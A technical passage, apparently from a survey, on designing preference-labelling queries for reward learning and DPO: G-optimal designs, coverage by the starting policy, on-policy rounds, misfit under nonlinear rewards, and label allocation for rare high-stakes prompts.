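When rewards have a joint normal distribution and each answer is a noisy sum of rewards, step 2 picks the pair of policies with the largest variance, and step 3 picks the query that reduces this variance most. The method is then a greedy transductive design, and Lindner and colleagues point out the connection to Fiez and colleagues' bandit problem. In simulated driving and robot control, they report better policies from fewer queries than earlier methods.

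If the candidates include the optimal policy and every difference in expected reward between candidates is estimated to within ε, picking the candidate with the highest estimated reward loses at most ε. The published algorithm instead trains a new policy on the posterior mean of the reward, and that policy may exploit a reward error that affected all the candidates equally.

For a language model, step 1 requires a complete training run for every candidate. Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, object that keeping a set of candidate policies can be restrictive in large spaces. They choose queries that are informative about the reward weights, using criteria such as A- and D-optimality. In a fixed pool, a substitute that takes less compute is to target pairs of responses that could each be the best for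 their prompt, as RAGE does.

### The targets side by side

The table sets out what each target gives when the errors on it are small.

| Target | Guarantee | Needed beforehand | Not controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs in the pool | Loss of at most ε, for every β and every policy over the pool | The difference vectors | Responses outside the pool |
| Best response against the rest | The chosen response is within ε of the best | The best response, or labelling in rounds | Errors of up to 2ε among the other responses |
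| Correct signs | The best response in the pool is chosen | Approximate gaps, or labelling in rounds | The sizes of the gaps, and so the effective β |
| Pairs weighted by π* | Loss of about 1/(4β) times the mean squared error, if errors are small compared with β | The optimal policy, approximately | Rare responses with too high a learned reward |
| Plausibly optimal policies | The best candidate is within ε of the optimum | A set of candidates that includes the optimal policy | Policies outside the set |

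On a prompt with 16 responses, one-hot features and numerical labels with unit noise, it takes 1,500 labels to estimate the reward difference of every pair with a standard error of 0.1. Reaching the same standard error on only the pairs that include the best response takes about 1,080. If only two responses could be best, or if π* divides its probability equally between two, 100 labels on that one pair are enough. If the goal is to get the signs of the differences right, the number of labels depends on the size of the reward gaps.

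The fifteenfold saving depends on having identified the right two responses. Labels on that pair carry no information about the other 14 responses, so the data could not show that one of the 14 is better. With shared features, the labels would carry some information about the others, but only about the qualities in which the two labeled responses differ.

### Strong optimisation and tight budgets

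The case for covering every pair gets stronger as optimisation increases. A low β or a large N shifts the policy towards responses with a high learned reward, which are disproportionately ones that the reward model overrates. The KL penalty does not reliably prevent this. Huang and colleagues note that a KL-penalised policy can fail to achieve a loss of order m√C whatever the value of β, because the penalty lets the probability of a response grow exponentially with its learned reward.

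Reusing the reward model also favors a uniform guarantee. A developer may train with several values of β, filter responses by best-of-N, and later apply the same reward model to a newer language model. Each use has its own optimal policy and therefore its own weights. A uniform guarantee over the pool covers them all, while a weighted design would require the developer to predict which use matters most.

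Weighted targets work better when labels are scarce compared with features. A design for all pairs must put labels on every direction in which any two responses differ. With 4,096 features, it needs at least 4,096 distinct pairs before its worst factor is finite, so 1,000 labels are not enough. If the responses from π* vary in only 20 of those directions, and pairs from π* are available for labelling, a weighted design can reduce the variance of the reward error under π* to at most 10/n, compared with a bound of 2,048/n for the G-optimal design. The other 4,076 directions may include garbled text, wrong languages and other failures that π₀ almost never produces, and a strong KL penalty keeps the trained policy away from most of them.

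A developer who is unsure about β can divide the labels between the two designs. If a share α follows a G-optimal design, the information matrix is at least α times that design's own matrix, so no factor in the pool exceeds d/α. The remaining labels keep the weighted variance to at most 1/(1 − α) times its minimum. In the example with three responses, if each design gets half the labels, the largest factor is 2.5. The variance under π* is 0.42 if π* equals π₀, which is 10% above the minimum. If people prefer the rare response, the variance is 0.72 instead of 1.10.

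## Responses and prompts outside the candidate pool

A design for the pool controls errors on the difference vectors in the pool, but training can make a language model produce responses outside it, and users will send prompts outside it too. If the reward is linear, part of the guarantee carries over, because a developer can compute the variance factor yᵀV(λ)⁻¹y for a new pair's difference vector y before paying for any label.

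### Checking a finished design

Under a G-optimal design, a new pair with vector y has a variance factor of at most d exactly when y lies inside the smallest ellipsoid around the pool. If y is three times a vector on the ellipsoid's surface, its factor is 9d. If y has a component outside the span of the labelled pairs, its variance is infinite.

Software can easily return a finite value in the infinite case. Suppose the accuracy and politeness example has a third feature, humour, which is zero in every pair of the pool. A trained policy then starts telling jokes, which gives a new pair y = (0.2, 0, 1). Under the even split, the pseudoinverse of V has diagonal entries 2, 2 and 0, so the formula returns 0.2² × 2 = 0.08. This makes the pair look more certain than any in the pool, although the labels contain no information about humour. A penalty on large weights doesn't help, because it sets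 the unknown humour weight to zero, so the reward model treats jokes as irrelevant.

A check on a finished design therefore needs these steps:

1. Gather responses that training might make likely, for example from other models, from best-of-N sampling, or from a policy trained on an earlier reward model.
2. Form their difference vectors and compute y − VV⁻¹y, the part of y outside the span of the labelled pairs. If it isn't zero, the variance is infinite.
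3. For the remaining pairs, compare yᵀV⁻¹y with the worst factor in the pool.
4. Add the pairs that fail, or similar ones, to the query set and compute the design again.

After training, the developer can repeat the check on the policy's actual outputs and buy more labels where needed. If n labels give y the factor v, then m further labels on y reduce its variance to 1/(n/v + m). In the earlier example with 12 features and 1,200 labels, the largest variance in the pool is 0.01. A new pair with a factor of 108 has a variance of 0.09, and 89 extra labels bring it down to 0.01. A pair in a direction that the original labels don't cover needs 100 extra labels to reach the same variance.

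A trained policy's responses depend on the labels, and training favours responses that the reward model overrates. The safety margin for the policy's responses therefore has to come from the confidence ellipsoid, not from a union bound.

### Response sets that keep changing

The check assumes that the developer can go back and label what is missing. This is impossible in the second setting that Scheid and colleagues study, where prompts arrive one at a time. For each prompt, the method receives a new set of responses, chooses one pair to label, and moves on. At the end it must pick a response for every prompt, and regret is again the loss on the worst prompt. They prove that if an adversary chooses the response sets, no method can drive the regret to zero, however many labels it collects.

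The construction needs only two features. The true weights are either (0, 1) or (0, −1). Each of the first T − 1 prompts has the responses (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which have equal reward under both possibilities, so each response is equally likely to win. The last prompt has the responses (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose rewards differ by 2. The method gets one label on this pair, and the better response wins with probability 88%. The best strategy is to choose the response that won. This choice is wrong 12% of the time, with a regret of 2, so the expected regret is 0.24 for every T. If the last prompt arrives after labelling has ended, the choice is a guess and the expected regret is 1.

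The same two kinds of pair cause no difficulty when the pool is fixed, because the decisive pair is known in advance and can be labeled repeatedly. A G-optimal design gives each kind half the labels, and with 50 labels on the decisive pair, the majority is wrong less than once in a million times.

The theorem is about the worst possible sequence of prompts. If prompts are instead drawn independently from one distribution, and a share q of them reveals the second feature, about qT labels can go to such prompts. But the difficulty remains when q is small. With q = 0.001, the chance of seeing no such prompt among 1,000 is 37%.

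### Coverage by the starting policy

Most preference data come from the model that developers are about to train. Kim and colleagues analyse how this limits what can be learned from the labels. They assume that a policy's weight vector has norm at most R and that each response's feature vector has norm at most 1.

Let S(π) be the covariance matrix of the features of responses from π to one prompt, averaged over prompts. If labellers compare two independent draws from π, the information matrix is 2S(π). The coverage of the optimal policy π* by π is the smallest number C with

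uᵀS(π*)u ≤ C · uᵀS(π)u for every direction u.

This coverage is large if responses from π* often differ in some respect in which responses from π rarely do. It compares features, whereas Huang and colleagues' coverage compares the probabilities of single responses. It never exceeds the largest ratio π*(a|x)/π(a|x) and can be much smaller. It is the largest eigenvalue of S(π)⁻¹S(π*), while the policy-weighted trace criterion is the sum of that matrix's eigenvalues.

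For example, suppose the starting policy π₀ gives one of two responses 99% of the time and π* gives each half the time. A one-hot feature has variance 0.0099 under π₀ and 0.25 under π*, so the coverage, which is the ratio of the two, is about 25. Only 2% of the pairs drawn from π₀ contain both responses, compared with 50% of those drawn from π*.

Kim and colleagues prove that no method can escape this cost if all its pairs come from π₀. In their construction one prompt has d responses with one-hot features, and π* is nearly uniform, but π₀ almost always gives the same response. Each of the others has probability of about e⁻ᴿ and appears in about 2ne⁻ᴿ of n pairs, so its reward has an error of order √(eᴿ/n). Summed over the responses, the error in the weights is of order

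d√(C/n), with C of order eᴿ.

With ten responses and R = 5, π₀ gives the common response 94% of the time. Of 1,000 pairs sampled from π₀, 889 compare that response with itself, and about 12 compare it with any given rare response. Under a uniform policy, about 180 pairs would compare any given response with a different one.

### Why on-policy rounds converge faster

On-policy DPO draws each new batch of pairs from the latest policy. After every round it fits a policy to the new labels, still with the penalty for departing from π₀. Let rₖ bound the distance between the weights after k rounds and the optimal ones, and let C(r) be the largest coverage of π* by any policy within distance r. Kim and colleagues show that the next round achieves

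rₖ₊₁² = ξ C(rₖ),

where ξ is inversely proportional to the batch size, up to a logarithm. A better policy has better coverage, so its responses make a more informative batch, and that batch improves the policy further.

The table shows this recursion for R = 3 and ξ = 0.01, with C(r) set to its general upper bound, e²ʳ.

| Rounds completed | Distance from the optimal weights | Coverage for the next batch |
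|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 403 |
| 1 | 2.01 | 56 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 1.3 |

If every pair came from π₀, the coverage would stay at 403, and reaching the same accuracy would take about 315 batches instead of five. But the first batch must be large enough to reduce the distance. With ξ = 0.03, the recursion gives a distance of 3.5 after one round, up from 3.

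Reaching a final distance of ε with a penalty coefficient β of about 1/R requires at least on the order of C/ε² labels if all the data come from π₀. On-policy DPO needs the larger of R²/ε² and C log(R/ε), up to further logarithms. With R = 10, C = 22,000 and ε = 0.1, these expressions are 2.2 million and about 100,000. The constants are much too large for planning a budget. With 12 features, the theorem requires each batch to exceed the coverage by a factor of more than 400,000, even before its logarithm is included.

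The analysis also suggests how to divide labels between rounds. If coverage grows quickly enough with distance, the batches can shrink after the first round, as long as the last one is large enough for the desired precision. The total number of labels is then of the same order as the first and last batches combined.

On-policy rounds address the overrated response from the previous section, because a policy that has learned to give that response will include it in the pairs labellers compare. At β = 0.1, the policy gives it so often that only about eight of 1,000 pairs drawn from the policy include a different response. Eight comparisons are enough to show that the overrated response is bad, since its true reward is 4 lower, but they provide little information about the other 99 responses.

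### A sampler computed before training

Kim and colleagues therefore also propose mixing on-policy pairs with pairs from a fixed sampler that covers every direction. Their sampler draws a prompt and then two independent responses to it. The labels depend only on differences within a prompt, so the relevant features are those measured from the prompt's average. That average depends on the sampler, which is why the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem doesn't apply directly. The construction of this preferential G-optimal design has three steps:

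1. For each prompt, find the distribution over its responses that minimises the largest variance factor of a response's features measured from their mean, using the inverse of their covariance matrix.
2. Subtract these means from the features, and compute an ordinary G-optimal design over all prompts and responses together.
3. Keep only the total share that this design gives each prompt. Draw prompts according to those shares and responses according to step 1.

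The best value in step 1 is d. To prove this, add a constant feature equal to 1, which raises the dimension to d + 1. The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem gives a largest factor of d + 1 for the extended features, and inverting the extended matrix in blocks shows that this factor is the centred factor plus 1. For K responses with one-hot features, the solution is the uniform distribution and the value is K − 1.

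Every factor under the whole sampler is at most d². Let g be a response's centred features and S(x) the covariance on its prompt under step 1. A factor of at most d means that ggᵀ is at most dS(x) in the matrix order. Averaging this inequality over the design from step 2 shows that the design's information matrix is at most d times the sampler's covariance matrix. Each factor under the sampler is therefore at most d times its value in step 2. Step 2 bounds that value by d, which gives d². It is an open question whether a better choice of prompt shares could reduce the bound to order d.

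The bound is loose when each prompt has few responses. If the differences between responses to the same prompt span at most k dimensions, the bound improves from d² to kd. With 16 responses per prompt and 4,096 features, k is at most 15, so the bound falls from 16.8 million to about 61,000.

The full algorithm takes two rounds. In each round, half the pairs come from the current policy and half from the sampler. The sampler's pairs in the first round make the reward error small on every response. The trained policy's probabilities then differ from those of π* by at most a constant factor, so it covers π* well. As a result, the on-policy pairs in the second round make the error small under π* itself. If ε is at most of order 1/d, the method needs on the order of dR²/ε² labels, up to logarithms, to reach an error of ε weighted by S(π*). Unlike the bound for plain on-policy DPO, this bound doesn't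 depend on the coverage of π* by π₀ or on the smallest eigenvalue of S(π*). An earlier method whose bound also lacked the coverage term needed on the order of d rounds.

A design over pairs improves on this sampler because it chooses the two responses jointly and never compares a response with itself. Its largest factor is d by the original theorem, and the two-round argument also applies to it. With numerical labels, one round of this design already bounds the reward error under any policy over the pool, and the two-round bound is of the same order when expressed in reward. The second round is therefore most useful when the trained policy produces responses outside the pool.

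In the theory, no prompt or response falls outside the pool, because Kim and colleagues assume finite sets of prompts and responses and compute the design over all of them. For a language model, this would mean every possible text. A developer has to use a list of candidates instead, and the sampler's guarantee then covers only the prompts and responses on that list.

### What the experiments tested

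Kim and colleagues tested on-policy training but not the sampler. In their first experiment, a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters learned to summarise posts using labels from a larger reward model. On-policy DPO kept improving over five rounds, while DPO on the first round's data levelled off early and got worse after the first pass. The on-policy runs received new labels in every round, about five times as many in total, so the test doesn't separate the effects of better coverage and more data.

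The second experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general chat and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The original model scored 32.0%. Three passes of off-policy DPO raised this to 41.3%. Three on-policy rounds gave 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4%, so on-policy training did better only from the second round.

In reward distillation, the policy learns from an existing reward model's numerical differences instead of yes/no labels. Without label noise, the error bound falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n, but only down to the reward model's own error. The existing method REBEL penalises departures from the previous round's policy rather than from π₀. If every round is solved exactly, K rounds have the same effect as dividing β by K, so the policy drifts towards giving only the response with the highest learned reward.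 REBEL's win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A corrected version reached 44.1% and was still improving.

### Policies as targets

A design can target differences between the policies that might produce responses, as Lindner and colleagues' method does, instead of listing the responses themselves. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) is an early proposal of this kind. In its setting, an agent acts over several steps in an environment it first has to learn, and labellers compare whole trajectories, which are the resulting sequences of states and actions.

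Their algorithm, REGIME, collects all its trajectories before requesting any labels. It first learns a model of the environment and uses it to predict each policy's average features. It then repeatedly finds the two policies whose difference in predicted features has the largest variance factor under the pairs chosen so far, and adds that difference to the information matrix. This is a greedy form of G-optimal design in which pairs of policies serve as both queries and targets. REGIME then runs each chosen pair of policies once and sends the two trajectories to labellers. Finally, it fits the reward and picks the policy with the highest predicted value.

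REGIME needs on the order of κ²d²/ε² labels to find a policy within ε of the best, ignoring factors that depend on the number of steps and the bounds on the features and weights. The number of labels doesn't depend on the number of states or policies. Because REGIME chooses trajectories without using labels, the same trajectories can be used to learn several rewards, such as one for helpfulness and one for harm.

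The factor κ² can be large because reward differences accumulate over a trajectory. If they reach 4, κ² is about 3,200. Zhan and colleagues therefore also analyse queries in which labellers compare two actions in the same situation, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards. If the differences between two actions reach only 1, κ² is about 26.

REGIME's search for the most uncertain pair of policies is also a problem. It maximises a convex function, which is computationally intractable in general, even for small environments whose rules are known. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* replaces the search with random draws:

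1. Estimate the reward weights from the labels so far.
2. Draw random weights around the estimate, with a spread proportional to the current uncertainty in each direction.
3. Train a policy on the reward with these weights, using any standard reinforcement learning method.
4. Compare one of its trajectories with one from a reference policy.

The drawn weights vary most in the directions about which the labels give the least information, so the trained policies tend to reach outcomes whose value is still uncertain. A version for pure exploration draws the weights around zero. It finds a policy within ε of the best using on the order of κd³/ε² comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. This bound has one more factor of d and one fewer factor of κ than REGIME's.

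A batch version collects unlabelled trajectory pairs until labelling each of them once would multiply the determinant of the information matrix by 1 + c, for a chosen constant c. It then greedily picks the pairs that raise the determinant most, and stops once the determinant matches what labelling every collected pair once would give. With 12 features, trajectory differences of length at most 1, c = 1 and 10,000 rounds, there are at most about 116 batches. The total reward lost during learning is of order √(κd³T) after T rounds, up to logarithmic factors. The random policies determine which pairs are available, and a D-optimal rule chooses among them. Unlike Lindner and colleagues' method, this rule doesn't favour comparisons between policies that could still be optimal.

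The experiment simulated balancing a pole on a moving cart, with preferences generated from the task's built-in reward. Over ten runs, the batch version with the D-optimal step reached the highest performance and used far fewer labels than the versions without that step. All versions did about as well as training on the true reward. For a language model, every draw of the weights would again require a training run. A few draws could still supply responses for the check described above, since they show where training might lead under different plausible rewards.

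### When the reward is not linear

So far every variance factor has assumed that the features capture what people care about. Suppose instead that the true reward difference for a pair z is θᵀz + m(z), where the misfit m(z) is at most ε in absolute value for every pair in the query set. Even with unlimited numerical labels, least squares then gives

θ̂ = θ + V⁻¹ Σ λ(z) m(z) z.

The resulting error in the predicted difference for a target y is Σ λ(z) m(z) yᵀV⁻¹z. Its absolute value is at most

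ε Σ λ(z) |yᵀV⁻¹z| ≤ ε √(Σ λ(z)(yᵀV⁻¹z)²) = ε √(yᵀV⁻¹y).

The inequality holds because an average of absolute values is never larger than the root mean square. A misfit of ε can therefore grow to ε√ρ(Y) under a transductive design and to ε√d under a G-optimal one. The target's own misfit is added to this. With 4,096 features, √d is 64. A misfit of 0.05 changes a win probability of 50% to 51%, but an error of 64 × 0.05 = 3.2 changes it to 96%.

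The error can equal the bound. In an example with four features, four labelled pairs have equal shares and the difference vectors (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1, −1), (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1). An unlabelled pair has the difference vector (2, 0, 0, 0). All five pairs have a factor of 4, so the design is G-optimal. The unlabelled vector is half the sum of the other four, so if each labelled difference is too high by ε, the prediction is too high by 2ε, which is ε√4. The same construction works for 4,096 features.

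With unit noise, the worst standard error in the pool is √(d/n), which equals the misfit bound ε√d when n = 1/ε². For ε = 0.05, the misfit can therefore matter more than the noise after 400 labels, whatever the number of features. A narrower set of targets lowers the bound. If the targets are available as queries and span 20 dimensions, a design for them multiplies ε by at most √20, or about 4.5, instead of 64.

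Worst-case designs can also hide the misfit, because they label pairs at the extremes. Suppose length is the only feature, and a short, a medium and a long answer have lengths 0, 1 and 2 and rewards 0, 1 and 0. The G-optimal design compares only the short answer with the long one. Each wins half the time, so the fitted weight is zero and the model predicts that the medium answer is no better than the others, though it would win 73% of comparisons against either. Reserving 10% of the labels for less extreme pairs would reveal this and raise the worst variance factor by at most 11%.

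Outside the pool, even the bound ε√d fails, since nothing limits m(y) for a new kind of response. The variance factor can't reveal the problem, because a response that is new in a way its features don't record can still have a small factor. The only test is to label some of the trained policy's own outputs and compare the labels with the model's predictions. Large errors show up quickly. If the model predicts a reward difference of 1.6 and the true difference is −1.6, it predicts that the first response will win about eight of ten comparisons, but labellers will choose it about twice.

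### Rare, high-stakes prompts

Some prompts are rare but high-stakes, such as requests for help with self-harm or building a weapon. A policy-weighted design gives these prompts almost no labels, and a G-optimal design gives them no more priority than garbled text. A developer can avoid both problems by making the high-stakes pairs a separate target.

One way to reduce the error on high-stakes pairs is to multiply their difference vectors by a constant before computing the transductive design. With a constant of 4, a standard error of 0.05 on these pairs counts the same as 0.2 on the others. Another way is to split the labels between two designs, as in the previous section, using a share α for a G-optimal design on the high-stakes pairs and the rest for a G-optimal design on the whole pool. If the high-stakes pairs span k dimensions, their factors are at most k/α, and all other factors are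 at most d/(1 − α). With d = 100, k = 5 and 10,000 labels of unit noise, a single design for the whole pool guarantees a standard error of at most 0.1 for every pair. Reserving 20% of the labels for the high-stakes pairs lowers their bound to 0.05 and raises the bound for the others only to 0.112.

If the pool comes from a model that already refuses dangerous requests, it will contain only different refusals, so the difference between refusing and complying may lie outside the span of the queries. Developers would need to add harmful answers, for instance from a model without safety training. Labellers would reject these almost every time, which makes it hard to estimate how much worse they are. Measuring that also requires closer comparisons with intermediate answers, such as evasive ones or ones with a minor safety flaw.

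These calculations assume a linear reward, which is particularly risky here. If the features barely distinguish a dangerous instruction from a harmless one, the variance factor can be low even when the predicted reward is wrong, so people have to check the predictions on such prompts directly. Neither Kim and colleagues' experiments on summaries and general chat nor the pole-balancing test in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* used a high-stakes target, so they don't show how well such a design would work with real labellers.
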